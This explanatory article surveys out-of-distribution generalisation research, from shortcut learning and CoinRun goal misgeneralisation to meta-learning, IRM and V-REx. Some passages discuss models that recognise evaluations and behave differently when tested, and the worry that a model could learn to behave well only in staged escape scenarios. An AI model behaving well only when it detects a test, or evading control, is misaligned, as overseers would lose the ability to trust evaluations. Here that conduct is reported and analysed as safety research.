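# Training AI models for out-of-distribution tests: better generalisation and the risk of tuning to the test

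## Distribution shift, and three ways of preparing for it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well in situations unlike those it was trained on. Models often lack this ability, sometimes in ways that ordinary testing hides. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned little about pneumonia and relied on marks specific to each hospital, such as a metal token on the scan, combined with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

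One response is to prepare a model for such changes during training. This can work, but it can also fit the model, or the choice between models, to the particular tests in use, so that a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere.

### Training, and what counts as a shift

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network (called an agent) takes actions, a reward function scores the results instead of comparing them with right answers, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

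The training distribution is the range of situations in a model's training, together with how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the model encounters later. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a shift formally as $P_{train}(X,Y) \neq P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the correct answers. This definition covers both a slightly different mix of familiar cases and entirely unfamiliar ones, so "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is a matter of degree. It also means that calling a model robust is only meaningful if the claim specifies which shifts it is robust to. As Yu and colleagues note, no model can generalise to a test that bears no resemblance to its training.

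A domain is one identifiable source or condition of data, such as one hospital, one photographic style or one language. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) uses photographs from twenty automatic wildlife cameras and treats each camera's location as a domain. Each camera is fixed in place, so the background hardly changes between its pictures. A classifier's error rate was 19.06% at locations seen in training and 41.04% at new ones.

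### Cows on grass, cows on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where a commercial image tagger missed cows on beaches. Nobody trained a cow classifier for that paper, so any numbers for the example have to be made up.

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A "grass rule" that answers "cow" whenever there is grass, and "camel" otherwise, gets 1,900 of the 2,000 right. A "shape rule" uses the animal's outline instead. Outlines are harder to recognise than grass because some animals lie down or stand far away, so we assume the shape rule is right 96% of the time on any background. We then test both rules on a beach set of 500 cows and 500 camels,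 all on sand.

| | Training set | Beach set | Beach cows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass rule | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape rule | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Using shape instead of grass improves accuracy by 46 points on the beach but by only one point in training. If training only lowers the average error, switching from grass to shape therefore barely helps, and it would hurt if outlines were slightly harder to read (94% accuracy, say).

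The standard check, testing on a randomly chosen part of the data set aside beforehand, does not help much either, because that part also has 95% of its cows on grass. With 200 test photographs, and if the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the grass rule would score higher by chance about one time in four. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image. As long as the test images kept the same positions, the scores could not show whether the network was using position or shape.

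Real networks weigh many features at once and need not settle on a single rule, but that doesn't prevent the error in this example. In the training set, sand is 19 times as common behind a camel as behind a cow. If an animal's outline favours "cow" by 10 to 1 and the animal stands on sand, the best guess based on the training set is still "camel", by 19 to 10 (treating the two clues as independent). So a model could use all the information in the outline, combine the evidence optimally for its training distribution, and still misclassify the cow on the beach.

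Grass here is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but not once conditions change. Relying on such a feature is called a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists several other names for this in the literature, including "Clever Hans behaviour".

The closest measured counterpart is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) reports that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the test set balances the combinations. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard image network on Waterbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures were exceptions, with a bird on the "wrong" background. The network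 scored 93.6% overall and 74.9% on its worst combination of bird and background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 exceptions, those figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. The few exceptions evidently helped a great deal, though even with them the network still relied on the background.

Knowing which domain each example came from gives further information. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but the link between cows and their shape does not. Pooling and shuffling the pictures, which is common practice, discards this information. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) objects that the first country's pictures would be enough to rule out grass, since a feature missing from a fifth of the cows cannot be what makes something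 a cow. That standard is stricter but brittle, because if a few pictures labelled "cow" contained no cow, the same reasoning would count against horns and udders.

Finding out which rule a model has learned requires a test like the beach set, and that test must be held out. Strictly, this means developers use it neither to train models nor to choose between training methods. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that forecast movement, shows one way to build such a test without collecting new data. It sorts existing recordings by a chosen characteristic, withholds the unusual end of the range, and lets developers train and validate only on the rest.

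### The agent that ran past the coin

The same problem looks more alarming in a system that takes actions. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with a practically unlimited supply of generated levels. The character starts at the far left, and the only source of reward is a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, running right had also led them to the coin.

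Raw scores can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a neater check in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible, and their agent's reward barely changed.

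Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or flails about. Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system, and use "goal" to describe behaviour without implying an inner desire. In one of their cases, they prompted Gopher, a language model, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to request. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?"

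In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The share of exceptions that training needs varies, so the 2% figure doesn't apply generally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that explains why rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. An agent pursuing the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels, so if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of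 the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. (The cow example has the same structure, with an α of 5%.) The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on the network and the task. In the paper's experiments with a mouse in a maze, ordinary training needed about 10% exceptions to correct the agent when the cheese usually sat in the corner, but only about 1% when it usually sat on a dish.

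### What "prepared" can mean

Randomising the coin prepares an agent for a distribution shift in one legitimate sense of "prepare". The word has two other senses, and it is easy to switch between the three when arguing about whether preparation is safe.

**The training procedure simulates the shift.** Random coins do this, as does the method Roder and Schweighofer propose for bird pictures, which cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other backgrounds. Trained this way without any of the 240 natural exceptions, their classifier reached 95.1% overall. Simulated-shift training goes further by repeatedly treating part of the training data as an unfamiliar test and updating the model to do well on it.

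Training in simulation can prepare an agent only for situations the simulation can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent with an automatic adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner maze, the agent still went after the cheese when only 1% of training levels placed it outside the corner. When no training levels did, the method worked only if the adversary could edit levels in ways that moved the cheese out of the corner.

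**Someone describes the shift to the model in text.** For example, in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), each training prompt includes a line giving the political perspective from which an evaluator will judge the answer, and an "unbiased" evaluator appears only at test time.

**The model infers the shift from experience**, without anyone setting out to teach it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI tracked a model on tests of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of reinforcement learning that contained no alignment scenarios.

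These can occur together, but they do not have to, as the CoinRun agent shows. If some coins are in random places during training, running right is no longer good enough, and the agent learns to cope with a shift that would have defeated its predecessor. Training does not push it to represent a future test, although from the outside it looks as if it expected one. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the agent is a feedforward network that turns the pixels on the screen into an action, with no memory of earlier levels. Nothing in its input marks a level as training or test, and going to the coin earns the same reward in both, so the network has no incentive to tell them apart.

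This argument rests on what the set-up rewards, not on an inspection of the weights, so a network could in principle still carry many useless distinctions. Memory does not seem to be the deciding factor either, since the agents that Shah and colleagues trained had some, and varied coins helped them too. But an agent of this kind can be robust without any concept of a test, so robustness to a rehearsed shift is not evidence that a model has one.

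### What "tuned to the test" can mean

The opposite worry, that a result is tuned to the test, is similarly ambiguous. People say this when developers tried many methods and kept the one that scored best on the test. Yu and colleagues discuss this as a leak of test information through model selection, which can happen without anything unusual inside the model. Suppose a team compares twenty training methods on the same 200 beach photographs, and every one of them would score 70% in the long run. The best of the twenty will typically score about 76% by luck, and the team will report that score. A method can also score best because it suits beaches, and then do worse on snow.

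People also call a model test-tuned when its behaviour changes because it recognises a test. Here the fault is in what the model has learned, and it can arise even if the developers compared no methods. It depends on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested. Awareness alone doesn't make a model test-tuned, since the model might notice a test and behave as before.

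The two faults need different checks. New beach photographs would expose the lucky method, because the luck would not repeat. But new tests that still look like tests would not expose a model that behaves well whenever something looks like a test.

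## Simulating the test during training

Scattering the coins in CoinRun or pasting birds onto new backgrounds changes the training data but not the training method. A more ambitious approach changes the method so that every training step simulates a small test on unfamiliar data. The best-known version is Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization (MLDG), which Li, Yang and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Generalize* (2018). Meta-learning here means that the training score depends on how well the model does both before and after an update.

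### A trial step and a pretend test

Suppose we have labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons, and want a model that will also recognise things in sketches. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L$ its loss, the average error that training is meant to reduce. One round of MLDG goes as follows.

1. Split the training domains at random into a pretend-training group $S$ and a pretend-test group $T$.
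2. Compute the gradient $\nabla L_S(\theta)$, the direction in which the loss on $S$ rises fastest, and take a small trial step the other way, to $\theta - \alpha\nabla L_S(\theta)$.
3. Measure the loss of these trial weights on $T$.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and adjust it so as to lower the loss on $S$ plus $\beta$ times the loss that the trial weights had on $T$.

The objective is therefore

$$J(\theta) = L_S(\theta) + \beta\, L_T\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_S(\theta)\big).$$

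The next round uses a new split. Training never uses sketches, and the finished model gets no further training when it is tested on them.

The word "test" is a little misleading, because the labels in $T$ do affect the weights in step 4. $T$ is training data too, so we should ask how much of the method is just ordinary training on everything. A first-order expansion gives the answer. Over a small step, the change in a function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the step (as a dot product), so

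$$L_T(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_S) \approx L_T(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_S\cdot\nabla L_T,$$

and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J \approx L_S + \beta L_T - \alpha\beta\,(\nabla L_S\cdot\nabla L_T).$$

Pooling the domains and training as usual would minimise $L_S + \beta L_T$, so any new effect must come from the last term, which we can call the agreement term. The dot product is positive when a step that reduces the loss on $S$ also reduces it on $T$, and negative when the step reduces one loss but increases the other. Because of the minus sign, minimising $J$ favours weights at which the gradients for the two groups point in similar directions.

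### The same thing with two weights

As an example, suppose a model tells cows from camels using two weights, one on the animal's shape and one on the background. Each clue, like the correct answer, is coded +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the loss is half the squared error. Shape is always right, while background is right for 90% of the pictures in $S$ but only 30% of those in $T$. Both weights start at zero, $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The table gives the push on each weight, which is the negative gradient.

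| | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Push from $S$ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Push from $T$ | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Pooled training | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Pooled training plus the agreement term | 1.86 | 0.32 |

Pooled training starts by increasing the weight on background, because $S$ pulls it up more strongly than $T$ pulls it down. The dot product is 1.00 × 1.00 + 0.80 × (−0.40) = 0.68, so shape adds to the agreement and background subtracts from it. Differentiating the agreement term shows that it cuts the update's push on background by 20% and its push on shape by about 7%.

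The term reduces even the push on shape because the dot product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. Gradients are long when a model has learned little, so the term slightly slows all learning, and slows it more where the groups disagree.

The example also shows two limits. First, the agreement term changes only the path training takes here, because shape alone is perfect and pooled training would eventually drop the background anyway. With imperfect clues, or training that stops early, the path can affect the result. Second, a pretend test does little to discourage a shortcut that it shares with the pretend training. If background were right 90% of the time in $T$ as well, the cuts would be 20% for background and 16% for shape, so the method would barely prefer one to the other.

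### The original results

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained AlexNet, an already old image network, on three styles and tested it on the fourth. MLDG's accuracy, averaged over the four test styles, was 70.01%, compared with 67.24% for pooled training.

A control run set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the trial step and with it the agreement term in the expansion. It scored 67.93%, so about 2.1 of the 2.8 points came from the new part of the method. The trial step helped most on sketches, raising the score from 55.29% to 58.96%. A variant that rewards only the angle between the gradients and ignores their length reached 68.43%, less than the original method.

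They also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The pole's length differed between domains, and the agent could not observe it. On three held-out lengths, MLDG scored 165 out of 200 and pooled training scored 97. That gap overstates MLDG's benefit because pooled training was unusually poor and erratic in this set-up. Even an agent trained on a single randomly chosen length scored 134. When the cart's mass varied too, MLDG scored 171 and pooled training scored 144.

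These were promising results on small problems. The DomainBed benchmark later found plain pooled training competitive with methods of this kind.

### Ignoring a shift or adapting to it

MLDG looks for one fixed rule that works in every domain, and sometimes there isn't one. *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, by Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a" with a hook on top, depending on the writer. A model that ignores differences between writers can only guess, but the writer's other characters might show which it is. If that person's 2s have no loops, the character is probably an "a".

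Adaptive Risk Minimization (ARM) trains a model to use such evidence. Each training round takes a batch of examples from a single domain, here one writer. An adaptation procedure adjusts the model using only the images. ARM then uses the labels to score the adjusted model on that batch, and updates both the model and the adaptation procedure to improve the score. For a new writer, the procedure adjusts the model in the same way, without labels. In the version that did best on handwriting, a small network turns each image into a summary, and the main network receives the batch's average summary along with each image.

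Unlabelled inputs can help only if they carry information about how to label them. If two people produced identical pages but meant different things by the same marks, the pages alone would not show how to label each person's marks. Zhang and colleagues say that an expert who knows only the distribution of inputs in a domain must be able to label them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the simulated shift matters by training the same summarising network on batches that mixed all the domains. The table gives accuracy on each test's worst domain.

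| | Ordinary training | Summaries, mixed batches | Summaries, one domain per batch (ARM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting of new users | 62.4% | 61.8% | 70.9% |
| Rotated digits | 74.5% | 63.5% | 88.0% |
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 54.1% | 58.8% | 61.2% |

On handwriting and rotated digits, the architecture alone did not help or made results worse, and the whole gain came from training it on one domain at a time. On the corrupted photographs, however, the best version of ARM reached only 61.7%, compared with 60.6% for a much simpler method that recomputes the network's internal averages on the test batch, with no rehearsal.

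ARM's results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, were mixed. ARM raised accuracy from 70.3% to 87.2% on identifying tumours in tissue from new hospitals, but the simple trick reached 88.6%. On classifying land use from satellite pictures, ARM lowered average accuracy from 53.0% to 42.0%.

Training a model to ignore a shift also gives it different incentives from training it to adapt. An agent that does the same thing for every pole length gains nothing from working out which length it has, whereas ARM explicitly rewards a model for working out what situation it is in and behaving accordingly. This is harmless and useful with handwriting, but some training for distribution shift therefore teaches a model to recognise its circumstances.

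### Choosing what to rehearse

The simplest policy is to vary everything. Domain randomisation, a standard technique in robotics, randomly changes features of a simulator such as colours, camera angles and friction during training, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. The randomly placed coins in CoinRun are a small example. Designers must decide how widely to vary conditions, since a very broad range uses most of the training on conditions that will never come up.

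*Active Generative Simulation* (Ma, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses trial training steps to choose which simulated data to generate. The researchers had ten real demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking cubes and hanging up a mug, and a simulator that could vary the task, table colour, camera angle and position of objects. A "rater" network gives each simulated example a weight. The method trains a robot policy on the weighted examples for several steps, measures the policy's error on held-out real demonstrations, and adjusts the rater to reduce that error. The simulator then generates new data similar to the examples the rater weighted highly.

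They fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on the resulting data and gave it 20 attempts at each of four tasks. It succeeded in 52 of the 80 attempts. It succeeded in 30 when trained with uniformly random simulation, 19 with real demonstrations alone, and 56 when an expert matched the simulated conditions to the real ones by hand.

A smaller policy trained from scratch succeeded 23 times with uniform simulation, 26 times with no simulation, and 58 times with the chosen simulation. On two of the tasks, increasing the number of uniformly generated demonstrations from 1,600 to 8,000 brought no improvement or made performance worse, while 800 chosen demonstrations did much better.

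So the choice of what to simulate can matter more than the amount. But the robots were being trained for a known environment, and real examples from it guided the simulation. Ma and colleagues note that the method can only adjust what the simulator's settings expose, so differences in lighting and background remained. They also note that a narrow set of target demonstrations can lead to narrow simulated data. The method is a good way to prepare for a shift that someone can already sample, but it offers much less evidence about how to prepare for unexpected shifts.

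Detecting fake speech is the harder problem because new speech generators keep appearing. A domain here is usually one type of "attack", or way of producing fake speech. In *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one attack type at a time and tested it on all the others. Accuracy often stayed high when the training and test attacks came from the same collection of recordings, but fell as low as 40.4% when they came from different collections. This suggests that testing on a differently labelled attack does not guarantee a real shift in the data.

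They then ran MLDG twice, using the same three attack types for pretend training each time. On a set of recordings outside its training data, the detector scored 67.08% when the pretend test used three attacks from the same collection, and 95.04% when the pretend test came from a different collection.

This large difference fits the two-weight example, where a pretend test with the same shortcut barely helped. But the pretend-test attacks in the successful run came from the same collection as the final test recordings. Some of the gain may come from training on that collection, and the comparison has no control that pools the same six attacks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that similar splits prepare a model poorly for the test than that dissimilar splits teach general robustness.

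When the gap between $S$ and $T$ was large, their gradients conflicted in over 43% of training steps, so the two parts of the update partly cancelled. Qin and colleagues deal with this by removing the part of the $T$ gradient that opposes the $S$ gradient, using a running average of the $S$ gradient for stability.

Qin and colleagues compared MLDG with training on the same data pooled together. When the training data came from one collection, plain MLDG had a lower error rate than pooling in only one of six comparisons, while the modified version had a lower rate in all six. With 22 attack types from three collections, plain MLDG did better than pooling on all six test sets of unfamiliar material, by 0.17 to 1.02 percentage points, but worse on both sets that resembled the training data. Qin and colleagues say the results need repeating with several random seeds, so small differences deserve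 little weight.

A related study raises doubts about why such modifications work. Qin, Lee and Tu (2026), in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, improved on both plain MLDG and pooled training in all eight of their comparisons. Their method takes the usual trial step and then moves the trial weights a fixed distance $\rho$ back uphill on the loss for $S$. Both movements lie on the same line, so together they amount to a single trial step of size

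$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha - \frac{\rho}{\lVert\nabla L_S\rVert}.$$

With the values behind the main results ($\alpha = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.01$), this is negative whenever the gradient's length is below 10. The trial step then goes in the wrong direction, and the agreement term changes sign and favours disagreement between $S$ and $T$. The standard explanation of MLDG therefore cannot account for the improvement unless the gradients were usually longer than 10. The method may instead be finding weights at which small changes do little damage, which is the study's own interpretation.

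### Rehearsal for language models

Meta-learning for language models has mostly had the slightly different aim of learning a new task quickly from a few examples. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a task. The training data are pairs of answers, labelled with which is better. Each round takes a trial step on one language and scores the resulting weights on fresh data from the same language. This trains the model to learn a language's preferences from examples, rather than to perform well in a language for which it has no examples.

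With only 100 such pairs in the target language, the meta-trained models improved win rates by up to 33.4% over baseline methods, according to an automated judge. Similarity between languages seemed to matter little. Models adapted to French about equally well whether they were meta-trained on Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish or on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi.

Here too, the most informative baseline is ordinary training on the same languages without the trial step. For a model with 270 million parameters, meta-training still beat this baseline even with 40,000 examples in the target language. For BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, meta-training was better at 8,000 examples and worse at 40,000 in all three languages tested. In French, it scored 65.2% against the baseline's 56.9% at 8,000 examples, and 71.4% against 73.7% at 40,000. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit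 to fade as target data became plentiful, which makes sense for a method that provides a good starting point.

*Decoupling Generalization and Adaptation in Meta-Learning for Large Language Models* (Vetcha, Xu and Liu, 2026) separates the effects of general learning and adaptation. Its system has one module that generates extra weights for a task from a few examples, and another that refines those weights by trial and error. On six kinds of test outside the training tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 42.9% with no extra weights, 42.2% with the generated weights alone and 47.5% after refinement on 20 examples.

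The generated weights did help on tasks like those in training, raising the average from 59.6% to 62.5%. On unfamiliar tasks, the changes varied widely around the average. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose by about ten points, while on GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems, it fell from 51.8% to 32.6% and recovered only with refinement. Essentially all of the average gain on unfamiliar tasks came from adapting to them.

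### Does this only move the problem up a level?

This is appealing for AI alignment because developers can check a model's behaviour only in situations they can set up and understand, but need it to behave well in others too. In *Aaron Bergman's Shortform*, Bergman asked whether we could directly train AI to generalise out of distribution, and *Half-baked alignment idea* sets out a way to try.

The proposal is to train a language model on simple English text, test it on advanced English without letting it learn from the individual test passages, and then give it a single score for how well it generalised. This is repeated in French, Korean, Arabic and other languages until the model can predict advanced Hindi after seeing only simple Hindi. Further layers of training would cover other kinds of generalisation, such as from weak opponents to strong ones across many games. Bergman accepts that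 the training data must contain the necessary information, so no system could learn to write Mandarin from English alone. The post reports no experiment.

One commenter asked whether this is just training on the harder text with one big update at the end. The expansion shows that much of MLDG is ordinary training on all the data, plus an agreement term whose measured benefit has ranged from nothing to a couple of points. Bergman replied that his version would keep separate parameters for each layer, and that the higher layer would work against specialisation in the lower one. That would be a different method from MLDG, so the results above do not show whether it would work.

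Another commenter objected that the idea "kicks the problem up a level". The question becomes whether future shifts will resemble the kinds the system was trained on. Bergman conceded that this was an issue but hoped it would be less serious at the higher level.

The objection describes the method correctly, and some researchers in the field say much the same. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues cite holds when training and test domains come from the same distribution of domains. The method therefore assumes that new domains will resemble old ones, much as ordinary training assumes that new examples will. According to an explanation of ARM from the Stanford AI Lab, knowing which shifts are likely makes it possible to simulate better ones. Nottingham (2025), in *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, argues for much more meta-learning on economically useful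 tasks, but accepts that it "won't give us off-manifold performance", meaning performance outside the range of those tasks.

Moving up a level could still be progress if the higher-level assumption is easier to meet. A new user's handwriting probably differs from other people's in familiar ways, and rehearsal raised accuracy on the worst-served user by more than eight points. ARM also did better than ordinary training on 22 kinds of image damage after rehearsing 56 others, mostly of different types, although simple adaptation did nearly as well. The language results are the best evidence that a rehearsed shift need not look like the later one, since Vietnamese and Hindi prepared a model for French about as well as Spanish did. However, the model also got 100 French examples to learn from, and BLOOM's original training had covered many languages.

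The higher level also has far fewer examples to learn from. PACS has thousands of pictures but only three styles to train on at a time, and there are only three ways to separate one style from the other two. Anything general the model learns about shifts has to come from those three splits.

The results seem to support the objection in cases where the rehearsed shift did not resemble the later one. The speech detector did badly when its pretend test was too similar to its pretend training. Vetcha and colleagues' generated weights helped on familiar kinds of task but gave no average gain on others. The mouse in the maze also fits, since it needed at least some training levels with the cheese outside the corner.

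This is a serious limitation for alignment. People worry most about the shift from situations that developers control to one where a model has a real chance to escape that control, and nobody can rehearse this faithfully in advance. *Broadening the training set for alignment* still suggests including decisions such as whether to evade human control in training, but warns that this might do harm if the training in effect deceives a very capable reasoner. A staged opportunity to escape is a pretend test in the same sense as $T$, and a model that can tell it is staged may learn to behave well only in staged situations.

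## Whether robustness to shift selects for causal patterns

Training on shifts would be more valuable if it favoured patterns that hold generally, not just under the shifts used in training. There is some reason to expect this. Showing cows in varied surroundings during training should weaken the link between cows and grass but not between cows and their shape, so a model that does well across those surroundings has probably learned the shape.

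Researchers have built training methods on this reasoning. A 2024 theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a robust agent must have learned how its environment works, but experiments on real data have been less encouraging.

### Rules that stay the same

Arjovsky and colleagues used their example of cows and camels to motivate a method called Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), where "risk" means average loss. They also give a numerical example in which a quantity $X_1$ influences $Y$, and $Y$ influences $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$. The two training domains differ in how much $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ vary, with a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

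If we predict $Y$ from $X_1$ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both domains. If we use $X_2$ alone, it is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. Using both inputs gives the most accurate predictions within each domain, but the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.909 in the first and 0.952 in the second. The rule based on the cause, $X_1$, is the only useful one that stays the same across both domains, and the only one that still works if something in a new domain sets $X_2$ to a million.

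IRM therefore looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training domain. Checking this exactly is hard, so the practical version multiplies the model's output $\Phi$ by a dummy factor $w$ and minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_w R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2_{w=1} \Big],$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in domain $e$. The second term is zero if rescaling the output slightly would not reduce the loss in that domain. If grass is a more reliable sign of a cow in one country than in another, no single level of confidence in it suits both, so a model that relies on it pays a penalty.

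Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the model must tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classified shapes perfectly would score 75%. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test. A model trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test score of a model that saw only grey digits.

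A predictor that stays optimal under every permitted change to the environment uses only the direct causes of $Y$, but training offers just a few domains. The paper proves that a few can be enough for linear models, though the number its proof requires grows with the number of input dimensions. It has no such proof for nonlinear models, which include neural networks. An invariant relationship also doesn't have to be causal. The ideal gas law, for example, holds across a wide range of conditions without specifying what causes what.

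### Penalising uneven errors

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler sign of a stable rule, which is that it does equally well in every domain. Their method, V-REx, minimises the mean risk plus a penalty on its variance across domains:

$$\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_m) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

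(The original adds up the risks instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.) Suppose a model could use either a background rule or a shape rule, with these error rates in two domains:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Mean | Variance | Mean + 10 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Shape rule | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

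Ordinary training selects the background rule because its mean error is lower. Any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough to select the shape rule instead, and $\lambda = 10$ does so by a clear margin.

Judging each rule by its worst domain would also favour shape here, but on Colored MNIST it would favour colour. Colour is wrong for 10% of the pictures in one training domain and 20% in the other, while even a perfect shape rule is wrong for 25% in both. The case for V-REx is that the change between the training domains may continue in new ones. One more step of the same size would raise colour's error to 30%, above that of shape. But if we apply the formula to the training error rates, $\lambda$ has to exceed 40 before V-REx favours shape, so the value that worked in the table would be too small for Colored MNIST.

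V-REx scored 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test, about the same as IRM, although Krueger and colleagues note that some results in that comparison came from tuning on the test set. They also made harder versions in which the mix of digits or colours changed between domains, and tried 340 random settings of each method. In some of the more extreme versions, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx did so with only 2% to 24% of the settings.

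The method also has trouble when one domain is harder. Suppose more of the labels in domain 2 are wrong, and the shape rule's errors are 0.06 and 0.26. Its penalised score is then 0.26, so the method picks the background rule, which scores 0.25. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did poorly but IRM succeeded on simulated tasks with this kind of uneven noise. In two simulated control tasks with added spurious features, however, V-REx beat both IRM and ordinary training. That is better evidence than Colored MNIST, because the settings were tuned on a third task rather than on the tasks used for the comparison.

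Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can reveal the causes of $Y$, but in the linear case the proof needs three different interventions on every input variable, so ten inputs require thirty interventions. It also assumes the risks are exactly equal. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that the variance penalty lacks theoretical support and propose a slightly different one.

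### What a robust agent must know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from an agent that is already robust and works out what it must have learned.

Robustness here means low regret, the expected payoff an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities involved. The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable independently of the others, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant. They also include random mixtures of such changes.

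Suppose an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under each of these shifts. The theorem shows that, in almost all environments that meet its assumptions, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. If $\delta$ is zero the model is exact, and for small $\delta$ the bound on its errors grows in proportion to $\delta$. This information is in the agent's behaviour under the shifts, and the theorem does not show that the agent contains a readable causal diagram.

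The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its payoff. This fits classification and excludes games like CoinRun, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such games. The best policy must also depend on the environment's distribution, because otherwise an agent could be perfectly robust with one fixed policy and no knowledge of the environment. Whoever reconstructs the model must know the payoff function and the list of variables. The agent is allowed to know which shift has occurred, which makes the result stronger because coping with unknown shifts is at least as hard as coping with known ones.

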